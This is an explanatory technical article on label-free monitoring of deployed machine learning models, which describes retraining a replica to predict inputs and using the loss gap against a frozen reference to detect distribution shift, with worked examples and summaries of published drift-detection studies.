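# Monitoring a deployed model by retraining a copy to predict its inputs, and the risk of learning from unlabelled data

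## Deployed models, missing labels and the ways data can shift

A deployed model is a machine learning model whose outputs people or other software rely on. It may sort scans in a hospital, rank adverts on a web page or classify the traffic in front of a road camera. Monitoring means checking, while the model is in use, that it still works as well as it did in testing. The direct check compares its outputs with the correct answers, but in many deployments nobody has those answers. Engineers can instead monitor the inputs by retraining a copy of the deployed model, or a companion network trained on the same data, to predict the inputs that arrive. A change in the retrained network's error is evidence that the inputs have changed.

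No single paper appears to define this whole scheme. Its parts, and the evidence for each, come from separate work on drift detection, anomaly detection and models that keep learning after release. Retraining on unlabelled data is also risky, because the network can adapt to a shift until the shift no longer shows in its error, or can learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct.

### How a model learns

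A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the output for a given input. Training means searching for weights that give good outputs on a set of examples. For a classifier, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label.

The search needs a measure of error. In the account that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) give in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, engineers construct a loss function, which turns the error on the training examples into a number, and then train the model to make that number as small as possible. They do this in many small moves. The computer takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. One such move is a gradient step:

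w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the weights of an earlier training run, usually with less data and smaller steps.

A network can train on deployment inputs because the formula does not require labels supplied by a human. Any loss that a computer can calculate from the data at hand will produce gradient steps.

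### Why the correct answers are missing

Before release, engineers measure a model's accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. After release, the inputs come without labels, and how soon the labels follow depends on the application. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) contrasts internet advertising, where labels arrive automatically and almost immediately, with medical imaging, where a specialist has to examine each picture. This takes time, and specialists disagree, so a label may be wrong. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Road camera footage stays unlabelled unless someone pays a person to label it.

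Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), distinguishes between monitoring before and after predictions go out. Operators can often calculate accuracy afterwards by collecting the true outcomes, but beforehand there are no outcomes to collect, and estimating accuracy is very hard and often impossible. Klaise and colleagues advise operators who lack outcomes to track statistics of the inputs and outputs as a stand-in for performance.

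According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), monitors that use no labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by making assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. The paper's method regains some certainty by using a small labelled sample to correct the bias in the model's predictions.

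### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The data distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each pair, and it splits in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be split into P(x) and P(y | x), or into P(y) and P(x | y). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is given the input. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x | y) is what members of that class look like. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that tests datasets, defines the kinds of shift by which of these factors changes. For example, a camera over a main road might sort objects into cars, lorries, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, using a classifier trained on clear summer days.

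**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. When fog covers the road in November, a lorry is still a lorry, so the correct labels don't change, but the classifier may do badly because its training data held few foggy images. Such shifts can be detected to a degree. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a test on driving photographs that treated normal conditions as the expected domain and adverse conditions as the shift. The detector reached an AUROC of 82.83%, which means it ranked a random adverse photograph as more shifted than a random normal one about five times in six. This figure does not measure whether any classifier made more errors on the adverse photographs.

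**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the council opens a cycle lane, and bicycles become much more common but look the same as before. This can change the best guess for an ambiguous image. Suppose a motorcycle and a bicycle are equally likely to produce a certain blurred shape. If the training data held eight motorcycles for every two bicycles, the blur was a motorcycle with probability 80%. If the road now carries twelve bicycles for every eight motorcycles, the same blur is a bicycle with probability 60%. The mix of images also changes, so a monitor that looks only at inputs may be able to detect the shift.

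**Concept shift**, which many sources call concept drift, is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. Suppose the road authority decides that electric scooters with a seat, until now counted as bicycles, count as motorcycles. The images do not change, but some of the old answers are now wrong. An input monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) treats this limit as mathematical, and better engineering cannot remove it.

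Fog also keeps cyclists at home, so it causes a label shift as well as a covariate shift. According to DataEval, real shifts often involve all three kinds at once.

### Learning to predict the inputs

Input prediction means training a network to reproduce an input, fill in its hidden parts or predict its next element. The correct answers come from the input itself, so the training needs no human labels.

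An *autoencoder* has two halves. The encoder squeezes the input into a much shorter list of numbers and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is 10,000 numbers, and the encoder might keep 50. The loss is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and its copy:

error = (1/d) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

where d is the number of pixels, x_i a pixel of the original and x̂_i the same pixel in the copy. Fifty numbers cannot store 10,000 arbitrary ones, so a low error is possible only if the weights exploit regularities in the training images, such as the position of the road or the usual outline of a car. DataEval builds a detector on the assumption that images without those regularities come out badly. Because the error exists for every pixel, it also gives a map of where in the picture the trouble lies.

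In *masked prediction*, the software cuts an image into a grid of patches, hides a large share of them at random, and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. The loss typically covers only the hidden patches. The missing information makes the task hard, so the network doesn't need a narrow middle layer. The same image gets a somewhat different loss under each random mask, so anyone comparing losses over time has to fix the masks or average over several.

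Language models predict their inputs through *next-token prediction*. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The average loss over a document tends to be low for familiar kinds of text and high for an unfamiliar language or jargon. A language model can calculate this loss on its inputs without modification. The road-camera classifier outputs only classes, so engineers have to build extra parts into its replica for it to predict images.

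### Alarm thresholds

These losses all fluctuate from day to day even when nothing has changed, so the operator sets a threshold and raises an alarm when the loss exceeds it. A false alarm occurs when the loss exceeds the threshold without a shift, and a missed alarm occurs when there is a shift but the loss stays below the threshold.

For a given score and amount of data, a threshold that gives fewer false alarms misses more shifts. Suppose the daily score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary days, and a shift moves the mean to 2. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, about 18 a year, and misses the shift on 36% of the days it is present. A threshold of 3 cuts false alarms to about one every two years, but misses the shift on 84% of those days. More data can reduce the misses without adding false alarms. With four times as many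 inputs in each daily average, the standard deviation halves, so the same shift moves the mean by four standard deviations instead of two. A threshold of three standard deviations then misses it on only 16% of days.

Very large batches cause the opposite problem, because a test on enough data will flag differences too small to matter. DataEval's reconstruction test handles this by treating every batch as if it held at most 75 images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the average error must then rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. Without the cap, a rise of less than 0.02 standard deviations would be enough for a batch of 10,000 images.

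Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often common drift detectors raise false alarms. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard table of census records with 14 features, drawing each day's batch from the same distribution as the reference data. One detector was the population stability index, a widely used measure that sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. With the customary threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records a day it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Fifty records spread over ten bins leave about five in each, so chance alone will distort the shares.

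A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions at once, raised almost no false alarms in Singh's runs, but it also detected almost none of the shifts he then added to the age column. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best. It raised few false alarms and detected shifts on up to 90% of the shifted days. These results come from simulations on a single dataset, so the figure of 200 records may not hold for other data.

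Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that it cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed counts in his paper are identical with and without it, so his study is poor evidence for that claim.

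### What operators use now

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of practice. It is a "multivocal" review, which means it covers both academic papers and "gray" material such as preprints, blogs and tool documentation. From 9,147 search results and a further search through citations, the reviewers kept 136 studies, 100 academic and 36 gray. Nearly half of the studies describe monitoring without any correct labels, apparently 52% of the academic studies and 36% of the gray ones. Another 42% of the gray studies need labels for some cases. Monitoring with few or no labels is rarely a goal in itself, making up 3.3% of the goals that the reviewers recorded.

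The label-free methods they found fall into a handful of families.

| Method | What it compares | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Recent inputs with training inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, population stability index |
| Output statistics | Recent predictions with earlier ones | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence now and before | Entropy of the predicted probabilities |
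| Feature attribution | Which features drive the predictions, now and before | SHAP scores |
| Auxiliary model | Two models trained for the same task | Difference between their predictions |
| Learned error detector | The model's behaviour with patterns linked to errors | Score from a second network |

Most drift detection uses statistical tests and distance measures, but Naveed and colleagues warn that the shifts these find may not affect the model's performance. There is little evidence that any of these methods work in practice. Just over half of the studies tested their ideas in laboratory conditions, and about 13% did so in industry. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, covers only production systems and identifies 78 sources that present a tool or an approach. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation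 and nine reported tests in live use. The follow-up also lists recurring problems, including badly set thresholds that produce so many alerts that engineers stop responding.

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues leaves out large language models and papers that only present a new drift detector, which include much of the work on reconstruction error. Its tables have no separate entry for a network retrained to predict incoming data. The closest entry is the auxiliary model, a second network that runs beside the deployed one, but it performs the same task as the deployed network, whereas a replica learns to predict the inputs.

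## How a copy of a model is retrained to predict its inputs

Engineers retrain a replica, which is a copy of the deployed model or a companion network, on the inputs that the deployed model receives. They also keep a frozen reference, which is the same input-predicting network as it was at release, and give it the same inputs. Retraining the replica does not change the deployed model's weights, and the deployed model continues to answer users. The replica's outputs are used only to calculate a loss and are not shown to users.

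### Three designs

In many image networks, an encoder turns a picture into a set of features, and a later part turns those features into an answer. Engineers can build a replica by copying the encoder and replacing the later part with a decoder that rebuilds the picture. *Revisiting Image Reconstruction for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) points out that this suits networks for semantic segmentation, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. These networks already consist of an encoder and a decoder, so a second decoder can use the same encoder.

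In *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2022) froze a trained road-scene segmentation network of 11.8 million weights and trained a reconstruction decoder of 0.95 million weights on the same images. When they let both tasks update the encoder in preliminary experiments, segmentation got worse, which is a reason to retrain a copy and leave the deployed encoder unchanged. An encoder trained to give answers may also discard detail that a decoder needs to reconstruct the input. One of their decoders, which received only the encoder's final output, had roughly ten times the squared error of a similar decoder that also received features from earlier layers.

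A replica of this design starts with the same encoder weights as the deployed model. If engineers retrain only the decoder, the two networks continue to extract the same features from every image. If they also retrain the copied encoder, the replica can fit the new inputs more closely, but its features move away from the deployed model's.

A *companion autoencoder* is trained on the same data as the deployed model but shares none of its weights. Engineers can add one to any model whose training data they still have. Bui and Marks (2021), in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, trained a classifier and an autoencoder on the same 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder's average error was about 2.4 on digits and 7.9 on pictures of clothing, on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 28. Bui and Marks credit the idea to a 1996 paper by Streifel and colleagues on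 electrical faults in turbine generators.

A copied language model needs no added decoder, because it was originally trained to predict the next token. The copy starts with the same structure and weights as the deployed model. However, companies usually fine-tune a language model to write useful replies before release, and the loss in that stage often covers only the replies. The released model may therefore predict users' messages less well than it could, so engineers should first fine-tune the copy on messages collected before release.

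The term "self-monitoring" fits the copied language model best and the companion autoencoder worst. If annotators had labelled many motorcycles as bicycles in the road camera's training data, the classifier would repeat the mistake, but the companion autoencoder's error would not reflect it because that network never used the labels. The labels did shape a copied encoder, but its new decoder has learned only to rebuild pictures. Even a copied language model is scored on how well it predicts a question, and it may still give a bad answer to a question it predicts well.

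### The procedure

The steps are the same for all three designs. The input-predicting network has weights θ and loss ℓ(x; θ) on input x.

1. Train the network on data from before release until its loss on held-out examples stops falling. Save the result, with weights θ₀, as the frozen reference, and make a second copy to serve as the replica. If this training stops too early, further training on almost any similar data will lower the replica's loss, even when nothing has shifted.

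2. Collect a window of recent inputs, such as one day of camera images. For a language model, count the loss only on the text that users wrote. Otherwise the replica also learns to predict the deployed model's replies.

3. Split the window into a training part B and a held-out part H. Successive frames from a camera are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the same picture in both parts. Splitting by hour or by camera reduces this problem.

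4. Score all the inputs with both networks before the replica trains on any of them. Once the replica has trained on an input, its loss on that input will be low partly because it has already seen it.

5. Update the replica by gradient descent on the training part:

   θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η ∇_θ [ (1/|B|) Σ_(x∈B) ℓ(x; θ_k) ]

This is the usual gradient step, with the loss averaged over the |B| inputs in B or, in practice, over a small batch of them. The learning rate η and the number of steps should stay the same in every window, because longer training can change the replica's loss even when the inputs haven't changed.

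6. Compare the two networks on the held-out part, which neither has trained on. With θ' for the replica's weights after the update, the loss gap is:

   gap = (1/|H|) Σ_(x∈H) [ ℓ(x; θ₀) − ℓ(x; θ') ]

7. Raise an alarm if the gap, or the frozen reference's loss from step 4, passes its threshold. Someone can then look at the inputs or pay for labels on a sample. If neither passes, return to step 2 with the next window.

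Suppose the camera takes 10,000 images on a foggy November day, and the engineers train the replica on 8,000 of them. On the other 2,000, the frozen reference has an average error of 0.016 and the retrained replica has 0.011, so the gap is 0.005. To decide whether that is large, the engineers can repeat the same steps on windows of ordinary images from before release and compare the gaps.

The replica can start the next window from θ₀, so that every window gets the same treatment, or from its latest weights, so that it accumulates what it has learned. Keeping the latest weights saves training time when conditions change slowly, but any harm from a bad window stays in the replica.

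*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke, 2025) divides most label-free drift detection into four steps: collecting a reference window and a recent one, representing the data in a smaller form, measuring the difference between the windows, and applying a criterion for drift. The replica procedure follows these steps but also trains a network on the recent window before measuring the difference, so it needs more computation than a detector that only scores inputs.

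### How a replica differs from similar arrangements

DataEval's reconstruction detector trains an autoencoder once on reference data, then uses it to score later data without further training. An autoencoder like this can serve as the frozen reference, but calculating a loss gap also requires a copy retrained on deployment inputs.

In a shadow deployment, engineers send live inputs to a second model that performs the same task as the deployed one. They hide its answers from users and compare them with the deployed model's, often to decide whether the second model is ready to replace the first. If the two disagree about whether an image shows a lorry or a car, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't reveal an error when both make the same mistake in fog. A replica's output is also hidden from users, but the replica predicts the image instead of classifying it, so engineers score it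 against the image itself.

Another test for drift uses disagreement within an ensemble, a group of classifiers trained for the same task. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) use it to look for harmful covariate shift. This method is closer to the deployed model's job than input prediction is, because it compares the classifiers' answers.

Retraining a copy leaves the deployed model unchanged, so a bad update damages only the monitor. Putting the updated copy into service is a separate decision. A model that adapts while serving users may train on the same input-prediction loss, but it changes the weights that produce their answers, so a bad update affects them immediately.

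### An early monitor for road scenes

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (2020), Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen tested a companion autoencoder for driving. They trained it on the same images as a segmentation network and did not retrain it afterwards, so their work covers the companion network and its score but not updating a replica.

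They scored each reconstructed image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

The score is in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a better copy. A fall of 10 dB means a tenfold rise in squared error. Any single image may be unusual, so the team compared whole sets. They stored a histogram of the scores on the training images, made another from new images, and calculated the earth mover's distance between the two, which they named the domain mismatch. If the bars of a histogram were piles of earth, this would be the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

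The tests used images from Cityscapes (German cities), Berkeley DeepDrive (the United States) and KITTI (one German city and its surroundings). The team trained one pair of networks on Cityscapes and another on Berkeley DeepDrive. They measured segmentation accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average of a score for each class. The score is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class in either the network's labelling or the correct one. The table gives the mismatch in dB and the fall in mIoU in percentage points, both relative to the training images.

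| Images tested | Cityscapes pair: mismatch | Cityscapes pair: fall in mIoU | Berkeley pair: mismatch | Berkeley pair: fall in mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 | 14.5 | 0.74 | 9.9 |
| Berkeley, training | 8.53 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Berkeley, validation | 8.29 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 | 3.77 | 9.7 |

Löhdefink and colleagues checked whether the mismatch ranked the image sets in the same order as the fall in accuracy. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and found 0.6 for the Cityscapes pair and 0.8 for the Berkeley pair. They call this a strong correlation, but they used only five image sets, and one was the training set, for which the mismatch and the fall in accuracy are both zero by definition. Without the training set, τ falls to 0.33 and 0.67.

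Löhdefink and colleagues proposed an alarm threshold of twice the mismatch on validation images from the training domain. For the Cityscapes pair, the threshold is 2.62 dB and flags all the Berkeley and KITTI images, on which accuracy fell by at least 30 points. For the Berkeley pair, it is 1.02 dB and flags KITTI but not the Cityscapes validation images, although accuracy fell slightly more on the Cityscapes images. They concluded that reconstruction is more sensitive than segmentation to a change of scene. They trust the mismatch to rank accuracy losses only below the threshold and treat anything above it as a critical shift.

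### From sets of images to single images

A car needs a warning about what its camera sees now, but filling a histogram takes many images. In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), Klingner, Bär and colleagues objected that nobody had shown the autoencoder method to work from only a few images. Bär and colleagues, from the same research group, responded to this problem with the reconstruction decoder, which gives each image a score. A curve fitted on labelled examples converts the score into an estimate of mIoU.

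They tested it on clean images and on images distorted in four ways at twelve strengths. Two of the distortions were random noise and two were adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to increase the network's loss. Across all these images, the correlation between reconstruction quality and segmentation accuracy was 0.90 on Cityscapes and 0.73 on KITTI. The mIoU estimates were off by about 10 points on average on Cityscapes. On KITTI they were off by 11.6 points with a curve fitted on Cityscapes and by 8.0 with one fitted on 50 labelled KITTI images, so a few labels from the new setting helped.

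The high overall correlation does not hold on clean validation images, where it was −0.01 for Cityscapes and −0.42 for KITTI. On KITTI, better reconstruction went with worse segmentation. Bär and colleagues explain that the overall correlation is high because stronger distortion lowers both scores, and that the correlation is rather low at any one distortion strength. The decoder therefore seems to measure how badly an image is distorted, and is little help in predicting which ordinary images the segmentation network will get wrong.

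In *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023) improved the predictions by changing how the decoder starts its training, which weights it shares and how it connects to the segmentation decoder. They found that the set-up with the highest correlation did not always give the best predictions. None of these three image-reconstruction studies retrained the monitor on deployment inputs.

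### The closest published methods

Several drift detectors retrain an autoencoder, usually after an alarm. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes a detector by Menon and colleagues that compares the errors on the current and previous batches and starts retraining when a threshold is passed. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes a similar 2020 method by Jaworski and colleagues. Their network learns one part of a data stream, the operator watches its loss on later parts, and the network is retrained when the loss indicates drift.

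*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes the closest match to the full procedure. An autoencoder is trained on the first batch of a stream and then copied. The original monitors the stream for drift and is retrained after each detection. The copy's errors are used to identify records that may belong to a new class, and the copy stays frozen unless someone confirms that such a class has appeared.

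The drift test compares errors on the current batch with 1,000 stored reference errors. It does this 15 times, each time drawing 30 errors at random from each group and testing whether the current ones are significantly higher. In Komorniczak's experiments, five significant results out of 15 were enough for an alarm. After an alarm, the method retrains the autoencoder on the current batch and empties the store. It cannot detect drift again until the store refills, which takes five batches of 200 records.

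Komorniczak reports that her method was competitive with existing unsupervised detectors on 1,950 synthetic streams of 40,000 records each. The method starts a frozen network and a retrained one from the same weights, but it never subtracts one network's loss from the other's. It retrains to prepare for the next shift, not to measure the current one as the replica procedure does. The experiments also included no deployed model, so the alarms could not be checked against a model's accuracy.

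*Likelihood Regret* (2020) compares a fixed network with a copy refitted to a single image. It uses variational autoencoders, which assign each image a likelihood, roughly how probable the image is under the model. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), these networks can reconstruct unfamiliar images perfectly, so reconstruction alone may not reveal that an image is unfamiliar. The method therefore adjusts the network to fit one image and records how much that image's likelihood rises. The rise should be small for a familiar image and larger for an unfamiliar one. *Likelihood Regret* reports that the score was effective on all the tasks it evaluated. Because the method refits and scores the network on the same image, it cannot show whether the adjustment would help with other new images, which the held-out part of a replica's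 window does test.

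## What the copy's error says about a shift in inputs

The frozen reference's loss depends on how unpredictable the inputs are and on how far they differ from the distribution the network learned. A shift can change both, sometimes in opposite directions, so the loss alone is an unreliable sign of a shift. The loss gap cancels out the unpredictability and leaves an estimate of the mismatch between the inputs and the learned distribution.

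### Separating unpredictability from mismatch

Suppose the network assigns a probability to every possible input, as a language model does. Let q(x) be the true probability of input x during deployment, and p₀(x) the probability that the frozen reference assigns to it. The loss on x is −ln p₀(x), and its average over deployment inputs splits into two parts:

Σ q(x) [−ln p₀(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p₀)

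H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) is the entropy of the inputs. It is the lowest average loss any network could reach, because even perfect probabilities leave some uncertainty about the next input. KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p₀(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using p₀ instead of q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

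Suppose a network expects 90% of messages in English and 10% in French. While that mix holds, its average loss on the choice of language is 0.325 nats, all of it entropy. If the mix changes to half and half, the loss rises to 1.204 nats. Entropy accounts for 0.693 of this, up from 0.325 because the language is harder to guess, and the divergence accounts for the other 0.511.

Engineers can measure the loss but not the two parts, because they don't know q. The retrained replica solves part of this problem. If it assigns probabilities p′, its loss on the same inputs contains the same entropy, which cancels in the subtraction:

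gap = KL(q ‖ p₀) − KL(q ‖ p′)

KL(q ‖ p′) cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed KL(q ‖ p₀). The measured gap therefore estimates a lower bound on the frozen reference's divergence from the deployment inputs. The gap is close to the full divergence when the replica fits the new inputs well, but near zero when the replica has barely trained, however large the shift is. The argument requires held-out inputs from the same distribution as the replica's training inputs. If there are few held-out inputs, the estimate can exceed the true divergence by chance.

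### An example in nats

Suppose each input is a single number, such as the average brightness of a picture, scaled so that the training values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The frozen reference has learned this curve exactly. Its loss on a value x is

−ln p₀(x) = ½ ln(2π) + x²/2 ≈ 0.919 + x²/2

The average of x² is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. On the training data this sum is 1, so the average loss is 1.419 nats. The table gives the result for three shifts, assuming the replica learns each new distribution perfectly.

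| Deployment inputs | Frozen reference's loss | Replica's loss (entropy) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (no shift) | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.919 | 1.419 | 0.500 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.044 | 0.726 | 0.318 |
| Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.8 | 1.419 | 1.196 | 0.223 |

When the mean moves to 1, the loss rises by 0.5 and the gap is also 0.5, so either number would reveal the shift. When the values bunch together around 0, the frozen reference's loss falls from 1.419 to 1.044, because most inputs now lie where it assigns the highest probability density. An alarm that responds only to a rising loss would miss this shift, but an alarm for unusual falls would catch it. In the last row, the average loss is the same as before the shift, so no threshold on it can catch the change. The gap is positive in all three cases.

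These gaps depend on the replica being flexible enough. If retraining could change only the mean of its curve, the replica would have a loss of 1.044 on the narrowed inputs, the same as the frozen reference's, and the gap would be zero. A zero gap is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Because both networks score the same inputs, much of the random variation between inputs also cancels in the difference between their losses. When the mean shifts to 1, that difference has a standard deviation of 1 nat on a single input. Its average over 100 independent held-out inputs has a standard error of 0.1 nats, so a gap of 0.5 nats would be easy to detect.

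### The control replica

In this example the frozen reference matched its training data exactly, so more training on similar data could not have improved it. Real networks never fit perfectly, so part of the divergence is already there at release, and further training on almost any similar data may reduce it. In the foggy-day example, where the errors were 0.016 and 0.011, some of the 0.005 gap may come from the extra training rather than the fog.

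Engineers can measure this part with a control replica. It starts from the same weights θ₀ and trains for as many steps, at the same learning rate and on as many images, but the images date from before release. Both replicas then score the held-out deployment inputs. With θ_c for the control's weights, the adjusted gap is:

adjusted gap = (1/|H|) Σ_(x∈H) [ ℓ(x; θ_c) − ℓ(x; θ′) ]

Suppose the control has an error of 0.014 on the foggy images. Then more training accounts for 0.002 of the original gap, and training on foggy images accounts for the other 0.003. If the inputs haven't shifted, the two replicas have trained on the same kind of data, so the adjusted gap should average zero.

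The control images should be ones the frozen reference has not trained on. Otherwise the control has less to learn from them than the replica has to learn from new images, and the adjusted gap will be too large. The control images should also come from similar time windows. Pictures from one day share the same weather, light and traffic, so a replica trained on a single day will fit that day better than a control trained on pictures from a whole year. This difference appears on every ordinary day, so it is not in itself a sign of drift. Controls trained on many separate ordinary days give the range of gaps to expect without drift, and the operator can use that range to set the alarm threshold.

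If engineers reset the copy to θ₀ at the start of each window, they can train the controls once and reuse them. If the copy keeps its latest weights, they have to keep training the controls too. In either case they keep the original reference frozen, because a monitor whose only baseline is its own recent state can miss slow drift.

### Unfamiliar images with a lower loss

The same fall in loss occurs in large image networks. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that calculates an exact probability density for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score photographs of house numbers from the SVHN set. They gave the loss in bits per dimension, which is the loss in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats) divided by the number of values in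 the image, here 3,072.

Glow had an average loss of 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 2.389 on the house numbers, so it gave a higher likelihood to images unlike any in its training data. When trained on pictures of clothing, it had a loss of 2.958 on new pictures of clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits. Two other kinds of network behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow networks made almost no difference, and neither did stopping the training early.

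Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. The two sets of photographs have similar average pixel values, but the values in the house numbers vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 as the narrowed bell curve sits inside the original. Their derivation is a rough approximation and covers only a simplified version of Glow, but it agreed with a further experiment in which moving every pixel closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets. Fog also reduces contrast, so a network's loss on a road scene might fall when fog arrives.

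They did not calculate a loss gap, but one can be calculated from their figures. They also trained Glow on house numbers, and its loss on new house numbers was 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 network's loss on the same images was 0.332 higher, or about 1,020 bits per image. The same subtraction for the handwritten digits gives a gap of 0.571 bits per dimension. In both cases the unfamiliar images lowered the raw loss but produced a large positive gap. The house-number network learned from a whole dataset, so a copy retrained on one day of inputs would probably show a smaller gap.

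### Refitting the network to one image

*Likelihood Regret* applies the same subtraction to a single image. Its variational autoencoder has an encoder that turns the image into a range of possible codes and a decoder that turns codes into probabilities for the pixels, and the method refits only the encoder. With L for the network's estimate of the log-likelihood, the score is:

LR(x) = L(x; encoder refitted to x) − L(x; original encoder)

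The name comes from online learning, where regret is the loss that the best choice in hindsight would have avoided.

Likelihood regret corrected much of the error that Nalisnick and colleagues had found. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw likelihood ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs about four times in five. Its AUROC for picking out the house numbers was 0.193, where 0.5 is chance, and likelihood regret raised this to 0.875. For a network trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC rose from 0.201 to 0.988. The results were weaker for celebrity faces (0.714) and for LSUN, another set of photographs (0.691), whose textures resemble those in CIFAR-10.

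The results depended heavily on which weights the experimenters refitted. When they refitted the decoder as well as the encoder, the AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.195 for house numbers and from 0.994 to 0.002 for random noise. With so many weights free to change, the network could fit any single image, familiar or not, so the improvement from refitting no longer indicated that an image was unfamiliar. Scoring a replica on held-out inputs guards against the same problem.

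Likelihood regret did less well on driving images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Systems*, Christidis, Charalampakis and colleagues used it to distinguish images in the KITTI driving dataset from images in two others, DDAD and Cityscapes. Its AUROC was 0.84 for DDAD but only 0.51 for Cityscapes, barely better than chance. The plain reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder did better on both, with 0.88 for DDAD and 0.79 for Cityscapes, so correcting for unpredictability doesn't guarantee a better detector. Christidis and colleagues adapted both scores as baselines for their own method, which reached 0.94 and 0.90, so other researchers might get better results from either score.

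### When squared error is a likelihood

The derivation of the loss gap assumes a network that assigns probabilities, but many replicas for images are trained on squared error. The two are equivalent if each pixel x_i differs from its prediction x̂_i by a random error that follows a bell curve, and if these errors are independent and share one fixed variance σ². For an image of d pixels, the loss is then:

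−ln p(x | x̂) = (1/2σ²) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)² + (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every image, so a difference in squared error is proportional to a difference in loss. These assumptions don't hold for real images, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated and errors are usually larger along edges than in a clear sky. The conversion to nats also depends on σ², which training on squared error does not determine. For images of 10,000 pixels, a gap of 0.005 in average squared error would be 2,500 nats if σ² were 0.01, and 1,250 if it were 0.02.

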